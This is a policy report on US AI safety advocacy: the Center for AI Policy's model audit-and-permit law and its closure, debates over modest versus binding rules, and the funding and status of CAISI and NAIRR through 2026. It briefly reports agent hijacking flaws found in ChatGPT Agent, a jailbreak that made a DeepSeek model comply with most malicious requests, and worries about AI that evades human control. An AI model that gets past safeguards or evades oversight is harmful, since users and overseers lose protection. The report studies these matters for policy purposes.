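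Green-Lowe also answered the objection that binding rules would give China the lead in AI. If China is sensible enough not to build a superintelligent system that nobody can control, he argued, it is in America's interest to be careful too. Caution would be a mistake only if a reckless American project would still produce a system that shared its makers' values, and China was also so close behind that three more weeks of testing would let it overtake the United States. He gave the first condition a moderate chance and the two together a very small one. But the three-week delay was his assumption, and a regulator that demanded further safeguards could hold a model back for much longer.

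The third argument was that congressional staff who already knew CAIP's proposals would have a worked-out plan when public pressure or a disaster made them want one. Green-Lowe did not expect to pass a law in any particular year. He cited the September 2001 attacks, which led to the PATRIOT Act, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Dodd-Frank Act on banking. Both laws had seemed implausible beforehand.

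Those examples support preparation, but they don't show that a law passed in a crisis will be good. President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and civil liberties groups have fought parts of it ever since. In an AI crisis, someone else might have a bill ready before AI safety advocates do.

More moderate organisations also favour preparing for emergencies, though they want to prepare different things. In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defence think tank, recommended regular reports to Congress on emerging dangers and contingency plans to help officials act faster on AI risks (CNAS 2025). The Institute for Law & AI also called for planning and capacity-building before an AI emergency. Agencies could do much of this without new duties on developers. CAIP thought Congress would also need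 a finished statute.

Finally, Green-Lowe explained why CAIP did not ask for more. He accepted that a global moratorium on superintelligence would probably reduce the danger more than audits would, if countries could agree on one and enforce it. But he saw no way to achieve one, and he preferred some progress towards a helpful policy to almost none towards the best one. Supporters of modest bills use the same reasoning against mandatory audits. They and CAIP agreed that advocates should ask only for what legislators would seriously discuss, but disagreed about what that included.

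### The model law

CAIP revised its model law in April 2025 and called the new version the Responsible AI Act of 2025. It relied more on private auditors and less on government officials than the 2024 version had, to make it more acceptable to Republicans. It exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, and systems with only narrow uses (Center for AI Policy, 2025). SB 1047's threshold had been $100 million for a single model.

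Before releasing a model, a developer would need an independent auditor to confirm that the safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing a permit. A developer without a permit could not release the model. CAIP usually described this as an audit system, but the permit also makes it a licensing system.

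The permit was meant to give auditors more bargaining power. A voluntary evaluator can do little about limited access or a rushed schedule except complain or walk away. Under CAIP's bill, a bad or incomplete audit could delay a product worth billions. Developers would still have an incentive to look for lenient auditors, so the system would depend heavily on the government office's ability to recognise a weak audit. The bill therefore gave the office special powers to recruit technical staff.

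Under the liability rules, if several parties contributed to a catastrophe, such as a model developer, the maker of an add-on and a user, each would be liable for the whole loss (joint and several liability). A developer could not then escape liability by leaving the risky work to a small partner that could not pay. The federal government could also sue when a model created a major security risk. Green-Lowe thought liability would give a company a reason, even after it received a permit, to act on dangers that it knew about and the regulator did not.

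The bill would set minimum cybersecurity rules for the largest data centres and require them to check who their customers were. Wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report the sales, to help the government learn who was building up large amounts of computing power.

The emergency powers would let the government intervene when an AI system was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control. Green-Lowe conceded that they would be useless if the danger unfolded too fast for officials to respond, and unnecessary if it took years. He had in mind a crisis lasting days or weeks. He feared that without rules agreed in advance, officials would hesitate over what the law allowed or overreact, for example by nationalising the whole industry. The bill included compensation for innocent parties.

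In its *Model Legislation*, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) called the bill relatively ambitious by the standards of Congress but also roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. The group offered to help offices that wanted to take up only one part. In January, *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) had already made three smaller requests of Congress: protect AI employees who report dangers, improve cooperation and reporting on cybersecurity, and require the leading developers to plan for safety failures and share their plans with the government. CAIP was willing to proceed in steps, although some of its first steps would have been binding.

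### Why CAIP closed

In May 2025 CAIP had ten staff, needed about $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left. In 2024 several donors had written it six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, but a year later CAIP's funding had fallen by more than half. Green-Lowe listed eight donors and organisations that had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours much stronger measures than CAIP did. He said none had given him a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was effective, and some had heard from others that CAIP was a poor use of money.

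Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported CAIP's closure in June. CAIP's mistakes probably contributed. It had hired quickly and put some people in roles that did not suit them, and two founding members had left early. Some funders also worried that lobbying could make AI safety a partisan issue or entrench a bad law. A government relations specialist who replied to Green-Lowe suggested that hostile press coverage of AI safety donors might have made them wary of federal policy work.

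CAIP's closure is poor evidence about whether Congress would accept an ambitious law, because donors ended the campaign before any committee had considered the bill. But it does show that a group waiting for a crisis needs money to pay its staff in the meantime, an expense missing from the readiness argument. At CAIP's rate of spending, a five-year wait would cost about $8 million. After CAIP closed, its draft bill remained available, but the relationships it had built over 406 congressional meetings were harder to pass on.

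Some ideas in CAIP's draft, including outside verification and a government power to suspend a model, reappeared in the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. That power would extend to a developer's internal use of a model, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. CAIP may have helped make such provisions familiar to congressional staff, but no public evidence connects its draft to the bill.

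### Building expertise before rules

Americans for Responsible Innovation made the main argument for modest measures in its 2025 memo on NIST's budget. It said that someone has to develop reliable ways to measure what AI models can do, and that no single company has much reason to pay for work that helps its rivals equally. The group compared NIST's role with the federal research that produced the internet's basic protocols. It also warned that budget cuts had worsened NIST's repair backlog and might force the agency to choose between its employees' safety and its core research.

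A legally binding audit requirement needs tests that work, thresholds that pick out the right models and officials who can tell a careful audit from a superficial one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lacked features standard in more established industries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzed an oversight plan from OpenAI and concluded that most of what the plan needed to work did not yet exist. If Congress had ordered audits in 2025, developers might have bought reports that satisfied the law but revealed little.

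The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also emphasised federal expertise. In *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, a statement on the policy plan that the White House published in July 2025, IAPS welcomed the proposed national security evaluations of frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Trump administration's new name for the AI Safety Institute, would lead these evaluations.

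CAIP agreed that this expertise mattered. When reports emerged in February 2025 that the administration was planning layoffs at NIST, Green-Lowe told Fortune (2025) that the cuts would severely damage the government's capacity to deal with AI safety. CAIP disagreed with the modest camp about what should come first. It wanted to start with a law that would create the office and give it a reason to recruit. Its critics could reply that the office would not gain experienced testers just because the law set a deadline.

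However, a voluntary body's lack of legal powers limits what it can learn. Developers decide whether to let NIST test their models, and an agency that depends on their cooperation may hesitate to criticise them. NIST is also a non-regulatory agency, and CAIP learned from talking to its employees that they did not want to host an enforcement office. Expertise built at NIST would help a future regulator, but some of the staff would have to move there or teach others.

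Americans for Responsible Innovation later asked for much more than funding. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) objected that no existing law or current proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposed that the government test models and inspect safety practices from the start. Licensed private verifiers might later help, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Developers would also report confidentially every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, and disclose important changes within four business days.

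That looks like an example of the stepwise strategy within one organisation, which argued for expertise first and enforcement a year later. But AI systems had also become more capable and the political climate had changed, so the group might have made the same proposal in 2026 even if it had never campaigned for NIST.

### The danger of fixing the wrong thing

Another reason to begin modestly is that a detailed law can quickly become outdated. Most proposals for frontier rules identify dangerous models by the computing power or money used to train them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that a law should instead cover large AI developers as companies. Developers had begun to improve models by giving them more computing power while they worked on a problem, so the amount used in training had become a worse measure of capability. Many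 important safety decisions also concern a whole company, including its security and how it uses unreleased systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan supported some regulation, so their criticism is harder for ambitious advocates to dismiss than a general complaint about red tape. A law based on the ideas of 2023 could have been regulating the wrong thing by 2025. CAIP's $1 billion cut-off might have missed a smaller company that copied a dangerous capability cheaply.

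An agency with the power to update the definition would need expert staff to do it well, which again favours building expertise early. But delay can also make existing practices harder to change, because companies design products, data centres and research methods while there is no rule, and changing them later costs more. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, drew this lesson from the early internet, whose designers paid too little attention to security. They wrote the report for the expert group that Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047.

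### Evidence first

The three leaders of that group, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar, published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in Science with 17 co-authors in July 2025. They wanted governments to base AI rules on evidence and to adopt policies that would produce more of it. They favoured testing before release, fuller disclosure by developers, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers who look for faults in good faith.

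Bommasani and colleagues rejected some politicians' and investors' use of "evidence-based policy" to mean waiting until a harm has occurred. They pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode, and they accepted simulations, experiments and historical comparisons as evidence.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied most directly to those who want to wait for more evidence. It argued that a very high standard of proof favours inaction, because some risks are much harder to document than others. Companies choose what to disclose about their own models. Researchers can measure familiar harms more easily than unprecedented ones, and many depend on the industry for jobs, money or access. A legislature that waits for evidence to accumulate by itself may therefore get a biased selection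 of it.

Casper and colleagues compared some calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, which emphasised uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison shows that industries can misuse such calls, but not that everyone who makes them is acting in bad faith. The evidence on tobacco in the 1960s was also much stronger than the evidence on AI catastrophe in 2025, because researchers had already linked smoking to actual deaths.

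The two sides differed less in their recommendations than in their rhetoric. Casper and colleagues listed 15 regulatory goals that would help governments study AI risks, many of them about disclosure and access. The article in Science recommended similar measures. Both positions imply more than research grants and voluntary standards. A developer with alarming test results has an obvious reason to withhold them, so a consistent evidence-first policy would require a transparency law.

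Supporters of the two strategies still disagree about what to do while the evidence is ambiguous. Those who want strong rules early emphasise that a catastrophe might be irreversible, whereas Congress could repeal an unnecessary audit requirement. Others answer that a bad rule can also do lasting damage, by delaying useful medicines or leaving the market to a few large companies. Better measurement of the risks would narrow this disagreement but not settle it, because people who agree on the odds can still differ over which risks to accept.

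### Credibility and false reassurance

Supporters of modest measures also argue that advocates earn influence through small successes. Legislators deal with the same organisations repeatedly, and they should be more willing to listen to a group that has already helped to pass a useful bill. A cooperative tone keeps a group in contact with whichever party holds power. In July 2025 Peter Wildeford of IAPS praised the Trump administration for taking AI security seriously and said his organisation looked forward to continuing to work with it.

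CAIP's history only partly supports this argument. Asking for permits did not make CAIP unwelcome in Congress. According to Green-Lowe, three offices accepted CAIP's proposed changes to their bills, though he could not name the offices without breaking Washington's confidentiality norms. None of the three bills passed, and outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered. The groups with more moderate requests also had few legislative successes to build on, since Congress had enacted none of the main modest AI bills of 2023 and 2024.

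Small successes can also give politicians a reason to stop, as Newsom's veto message suggested. Most voters will not know whether a new institute or standard binds anyone. Advocates of modest bills can reduce this risk by stating plainly, when a bill passes, what it does not require.

Strong laws can create false reassurance too. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, warned that government approval might make people less vigilant after a model's release, when he wanted monitoring and improvement to continue. Helen Toner of CSET added that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use models inside their own companies. A barrier to release would not address those risks, and could lengthen the time when only the developer has access to a powerful model. This is a serious criticism of any law that relies mainly on release permits,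 as much of CAIP's draft does.

### Those who think audits are too weak

MIRI, a research institute in California, believed CAIP's audits would not have addressed the central problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, explained why in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025. Developers train modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the output improves, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what a system will try to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligent system built this way would almost certainly pursue aims incompatible with human survival. They think no available safety plan would prevent this, even if an auditor confirmed that the developer had followed it.

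They therefore want an international ban on developing superintelligence. To enforce it, they suggest that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. This limit would cover far more organisations than CAIP's $1 billion threshold. The proposal is consistent with their estimate of the danger, but it would need agreement between the United States and China as well as 60 votes in the Senate.

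Green-Lowe had written that talk of a pause ended meetings with congressional staff. ControlAI, a London group that campaigns against superintelligence, reported better results among British lawmakers. By May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies, and found that few knew much about the risks. By December more than 100 had backed its campaign. The campaign's statement mentioned the risk of extinction, warned that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security, and asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

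These results suggest that advocates can discuss extinction with elected politicians and keep their attention. They are weaker evidence of support for a ban, because the signatories called for regulation without specifying what kind and did not commit to supporting a bill. If all 100 had sat in Westminster, they would have been about 7 per cent of the members of its two chambers. The British government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

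The two groups also asked for different things. Green-Lowe met congressional staff whose job was to assess whether a policy could become law, while ControlAI asked lawmakers for a public statement of concern. A politician might gladly sign such a statement but lose interest when given a 40-page bill. An American campaign using ControlAI's method would test Green-Lowe's view more fairly.

### Dividing the work

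The division of labour that Green-Lowe favoured, with different organisations pursuing different strategies, lets each one keep a consistent public position. A group that asks for voluntary standards and then for federal permits may confuse its allies and confirm its opponents' suspicions.

Cooperation also helps when congressional offices ask what other groups think of a policy, as they often asked CAIP. Offices wanted to know who would support or oppose a bill before they spent time on it. A moderate group can say that an ambitious bill goes too far but addresses a real problem, and the ambitious group can support a modest law as a start. This cooperation is a better reason to maintain both kinds of group than the hope that radical demands will make moderate ones more popular, an effect for which experiments have found little support.

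The arrangement works only while the two kinds of group want compatible laws. Suppose Congress offers generous funding for NIST in return for a ban on state AI rules. A moderate group might accept, because the money would build the expertise it has campaigned for. An ambitious group would probably refuse, because the ban would stop it from pursuing binding laws in state legislatures, where they had the best chance of passing. Each group would have to oppose the other in public or give up something central to its mission.

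It also depends on funders supporting both kinds of work. After CAIP closed, Congress heard from many researchers and several moderate groups, but from few professional lobbyists with a detailed bill for binding federal audits.

### Critics of binding frontier law

Some critics think an ambitious law would do harm even if it passed easily and lasted. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* criticized the first version of the RAISE Act, a New York bill on frontier models. The coalition argued that developers improve AI by testing and revising it quickly, so fixed requirements before release would slow every product built on their models. It added that consumers might be less safe if developers spent their time on checklists that technical progress soon made obsolete. It also objected to holding developers responsible for what others did with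 their models.

Project DISCO, a publication of the technology trade group CCIA, opposed proposals to add mandatory outside audits to the New York bill. It argued that auditors find it as hard as developers do to detect severe harms in advance, so permanent audits would add costs without demonstrable safety benefits. It also noted that the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models let companies choose internal assessments.

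This objection is strongest when nobody knows how to test for a danger. But an independent auditor can help even when it uses the same tools as the company, because it has less reason to overlook a bad result before a product launch. To deal with the uneven quality of current methods, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. A single binding law could then follow the stepwise approach by requiring the lowest level at first and higher levels as the methods improve.

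Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who had criticised SB 1047, predicted in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would transform society over decades, at a pace set by how quickly organisations could adopt it. If so, governments would have time to strengthen their defences and correct mistakes. They worried that licences and limits on who may develop powerful models would concentrate the technology in a few companies, so that a flaw in one system could affect everyone. They preferred research funding, incident reporting and better protection of likely targets, such as computer networks.

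If AI changes gradually, most of CAIP's proposals would solve the wrong problem. But policies designed for gradual change might leave the public exposed to a sudden danger that no ordinary defence could contain if change is faster than expected. Legislators cannot tell from the text of a bill how fast AI will change, so their choice of strategy depends partly on a forecast.

### A worked comparison

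The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how these arguments interact. It assigns a benefit of 1 to a modest law that survives and 20 to an ambitious law that survives.

| | Modest law | Ambitious law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Chance of surviving if passed | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Benefit if it survives | 1 | 20 |
| Expected benefit | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The expected benefit is the product of the first three rows. It is slightly higher for the ambitious law, even though that law is one-twelfth as likely to pass. But the result depends heavily on the assumed benefit, and the modest law would have the higher expected benefit if the ambitious one did less than 16.8 times as much good.

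A change of two percentage points in the ambitious law's chance of passing, too small for anyone to notice, can decide which strategy looks better. Suppose passing the modest law builds expertise and support, which raises the ambitious law's chance from 5 to 7 per cent. An ambitious law that passes has an expected benefit of 10, so the increase is worth 0.2. The modest law has a 60 per cent chance of passing, so this adds 0.12 to its value and brings its total to 0.54, more than the ambitious law's. If passing the modest law instead reassures legislators that they have done enough, and the ambitious law's chance falls to 3 per cent, the modest law's total drops to 0.30.

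These totals include everything each law would achieve, even what would have happened without any campaign. An advocate deciding how to spend a year should count only the difference the campaign makes. Suppose a campaign for the modest law raises its chance from 58 to 60 per cent. The gain is 0.02 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.014. If an equally expensive campaign raises the ambitious law's chance from 4.5 to 5 per cent, the gain is 0.005 × 0.5 × 20, or 0.05. By this measure, the ambitious campaign achieves more than three times as much, which is Green-Lowe's first argument in numerical form.

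The ambitious campaign's lead could easily disappear. The modest campaign would catch up if it raised its bill's chance by about seven points instead of two, as a single endorser might do for a neglected bill, or if the ambitious campaign raised its own bill's chance by only 0.14 points. The ambitious campaign would also cancel its own gain if it provoked opponents into fighting every AI bill and so reduced the modest law's chance by seven points.

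People in this dispute would fill in the benefit row very differently. Yudkowsky and Soares would give both laws a value close to zero. Some of R Street's allies would give the ambitious law a negative value, in which case raising its chance of passing would do harm. Green-Lowe's argument holds only if audits prevent far more damage than standards do. Much of the apparent disagreement about political tactics is therefore about how dangerous AI is and whether audits would help.

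Research offers a rough guide to only one of these inputs, the chance of survival. That guide comes from Berry and colleagues' work on federal programmes, few of which resembled an AI law. Nobody has measured how much harm either kind of law would prevent, or whether a modest AI law makes a stronger one more likely. The effect of a campaign on a bill's chances is just as uncertain. By a standard statistical calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 4.5 to 5 per cent would require roughly 28,000 bills with a campaign and 28,000 comparable bills without one, far more than all the bills members introduced in 2023 and 2024.

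## 2025 and 2026: what became of the standards body and the research resource

Two of the modest measures that people had urged CAIP to pursue already existed in some form when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. NIST had the US AI Safety Institute, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) was running a pilot of NAIRR. Congress had never established either one by law, so both depended on Biden administration decisions that a new president could reverse.

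Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, so frontier developers no longer had to report their training runs and safety tests to the Commerce Department. The institute, which the Biden administration had announced within a week of the order, survived because the Commerce Department had set it up separately and could choose to keep it. Working with the institute was voluntary, unlike the reporting, so developers had little reason to want it closed.

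The institute lost staff, including its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who left in February 2025. That month the administration was planning layoffs at NIST, concentrated on probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. The institute was barely a year old, so it was bound to have many of them.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the standards body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026). But the centre kept testing frontier models for much the same dangers as before, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The White House's AI Action Plan confirmed that role in July.

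The R Street Institute expected the conversion to make the body easier for Congress to endorse, because its job was now to promote AI instead of restricting it. The new mission does include aims that a safety institute would not have had. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the body's budget request for fiscal 2027 refers to American "marketplace dominance" and to frontier AI that protects free speech and American values.

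### Three years at $10 million

The table shows what Congress provided from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026 and what the administration requested for fiscal 2027. The NIST figures from fiscal 2025 onwards come from a budget presentation that Szakal and a colleague gave in June 2026.

| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute | 10 | 10 | 10 | 28 |
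| NIST laboratory programmes, without earmarks | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 |
| NIST total, without earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 |
| NIST total, with earmarks | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 |

For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $831.9 million for NIST, about $628 million less than before (NIST, 2025). Nearly half of that reduction came from dropping earmarks, but the rest would still have cut the agency's own budget by 28 per cent. Congress instead raised the total by 60 per cent from the previous year, but almost all of the increase went to earmarks, and the laboratory programmes received slightly less than in fiscal 2025.

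CAISI's share did not grow. The statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending act, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. Such statements do not have the force of law, but agencies normally follow them. Szakal lists CAISI at $11 million that year, so NIST may have added a little money from elsewhere.

For fiscal 2027, the administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget by $17 million, to $28 million, while cutting most of NIST's other work. (The House Science Committee gives the requested total as $27 million, apparently because it leaves out just under $1 million of adjustments to existing work.) The request would also pay for 34 new positions in NIST's AI programme. The administration had at first distanced itself from the institute but was now trying to expand it, which supports the argument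 that modest bodies can win over sceptics.

The money for CAISI's increase would probably have to come from NIST's other research. House appropriators proposed $725.4 million for the laboratory programmes, even less than the president had requested. If CAISI received its full increase within that sum, the laboratories' other work would lose about 16 per cent of its funding.

Money also limits whom the centre can hire. At a House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that people able to test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the 2024 House bill on the institute, thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million a year.

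In June, the House science committee unanimously approved a new bill from Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. He offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the larger amount. A broader House draft, described in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), would also establish the centre in law, with $100 million a year.

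### Testing by agreement

CAISI's access to models depends on the companies that make them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in 2024 and renegotiated them under the new administration. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, 2026).

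Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. A normal model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, so a tester learns little about whether it could help if somebody got past the refusal. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and a task force brings in specialists from other agencies. CAISI has much better access than outside researchers usually get, though it had no power to compel developers to provide it.

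In at least one clear case, the testing changed a product. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can operate a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could have taken control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The case shows that voluntary testing can find problems the developer missed. But a company has its own reasons to fix such flaws, since customers would not want an agent that strangers could hijack, so the case is not evidence that a developer would delay a profitable model because the government's testers were worried about it.

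The centre also published evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. In the first evaluation, a common method of getting round safeguards made one DeepSeek model comply with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Such reports help businesses choose a model. They also suited an administration that wanted foreign buyers to prefer American AI, so publishing them is only weak evidence that the centre could have criticised an American developer as openly.

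Some of CAISI's other work is closer to NIST's traditional role. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes an initiative on standards for AI agents and a project with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluating systems while keeping data confidential. A later audit law would need this kind of work, though its value for that purpose will depend on whether auditors can use the results.

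### The centre loses its public voice

In May 2026 the White House became more interested in testing models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the administration was considering a system of advance clearance. Supporters of the modest strategy might have expected NIST's accumulated expertise to prove useful at this point.

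Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the leading role to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. They also had to design a voluntary scheme through which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. They must consult the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. It expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

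The NSA's director both sets the threshold that brings a model into the scheme and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes, and proposes that independent, federally funded research centres check the assessments. The order covers only cyber capabilities and sets up no comparable process for biological weapons or for models that evade human control.

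A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the new system in place, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026). Two months earlier, the administration had asked Congress for $5 million to support research on frontier models and the publication of evaluations. Later in June, Sen. Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House to ask that it let CAISI publish as much as possible. He also praised the centre's reports on DeepSeek and suggested that it could work with the NSA (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

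The centre also had little influence over the largest decisions about models that summer. The administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI appears to have tested the restricted technology days before the decision, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) attributes the outcome to a contest among the president's advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. That account relies partly on unnamed sources. If it is right, officials had real power over a release and did not need to listen to the government's own expert testers when using it.

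Five Democratic senators called this approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in an August letter and said that a rigorous process would require a statute (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, 2026). The White House finished its voluntary testing framework that month but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the testing CAISI does under the new arrangements, or what happens when a model does badly.

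CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, reportedly because of his connection with Anthropic, which the White House was fighting in court. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. NIST's director then took charge of the centre temporarily.

The centre changed its name again that autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order changed no statute, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The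 Information. In that report, a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Some people thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the industry. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes both views and reports that the centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research in November.

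### What each part rests on

"CAISI survived" could refer to several things with different legal protection. The table separates them and includes NAIRR.

| Part | What it rests on | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's voluntary framework for AI risks | The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which ordered NIST to develop it | Congress, though developers can ignore it |
| CAISI's existence, name and mission | Decisions by the commerce secretary and the president | Either of them |
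| CAISI's money | Yearly appropriations to NIST, with guidance on the centre's share | Congress |
| Publication of its evaluations | Permission from the administration | The White House, as it did in June 2026 |
| Access to unreleased models | Agreements with developers | A developer or the government |
| Testing under the June 2026 order | An executive order and developers' consent | The president, or any developer for its own models |
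| The NAIRR pilot | NSF's general budget and donated resources | NSF, Congress or the donors |

Only one AI-specific duty in the table comes from an act of Congress, passed in 2020. Obernolte's 2026 bill would build on that act, and a draft of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which appears to be an early text of the bill, would insert the new provisions into the 2020 statute. The stepwise strategy is working roughly as its supporters describe, but slowly. Nearly six years after the first act, the bill that would be the second step had cleared one committee.

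A founding statute would have protected some of these parts better than others. It could have stopped a secretary from abolishing CAISI and required the centre to publish its findings, with exceptions for dangerous details. But it would not have guaranteed a larger budget. The House bill of 2024 authorised $10 million for the first year, the same amount the institute received without it. A law based on voluntary testing also would not have stopped Trump from giving the NSA a new job.

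### NAIRR remains a pilot

NAIRR faced fewer difficulties than CAISI. NSF could continue the pilot under its ordinary powers after Trump revoked the order that had started it. The administration's AI Action Plan endorsed a lean, lasting organisation to run NAIRR, and in 2025 NSF asked for proposals for an operating centre. By late that year the pilot had connected more than 400 research teams with computing, data or models.

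Those resources come partly from federal supercomputers and partly from companies. At the pilot's launch, Nvidia promised $30 million worth of computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud computing credits. Together, the pledges equal about 2 per cent of the $2.6 billion that the federal task force had recommended for NAIRR over six years. This comparison leaves out the federal machines and the other donors, but it suggests that donations are far from replacing the planned appropriation.

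Donated computing also poses a problem for safety research, because researchers who study a company's models may worry that the company won't renew its gift. Federal funding would make them more independent of developers, although it would leave them dependent on NSF. The administration's fiscal 2027 request would cut NSF's regular funding by $4.8 billion, to $4 billion. The NAIRR pilot has no protected funding, so a cut that large would force it to compete with almost everything else the agency pays for. Congress rejected a similar request the year before.

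The CREATE AI Act had still not reached a House vote in September 2026, even though Congress had turned its attention to AI, which Green-Lowe had expected to be enough for bills of this kind. That month, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to act on the bill and other AI legislation (ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*, 2026).

That doesn't prove CAIP should have worked on the NAIRR bill. Members of both parties had supported it for more than three years without managing to advance it, and two extra lobbyists might not have made a difference. NAIRR is also an indirect safety measure, which may help academics find faults in AI systems but does not oblige developers to fix them.

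### The British institute

Britain's institute also lacks a founding statute and cannot force developers to cooperate. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 general election and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Both countries' institutes survived a change of government and lost "safety" from their names within a few months of each other.

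The British government gave its institute, AISI, much more money than CAISI received. AP puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer estimates that AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. These estimates imply that AISI's budget is about $60 million to $80 million a year. A British government can usually rely on its majority in the House of Commons to fund an institute, whereas an American president who wants $28 million for CAISI has to ask a Congress that may already be cutting the rest of NIST.

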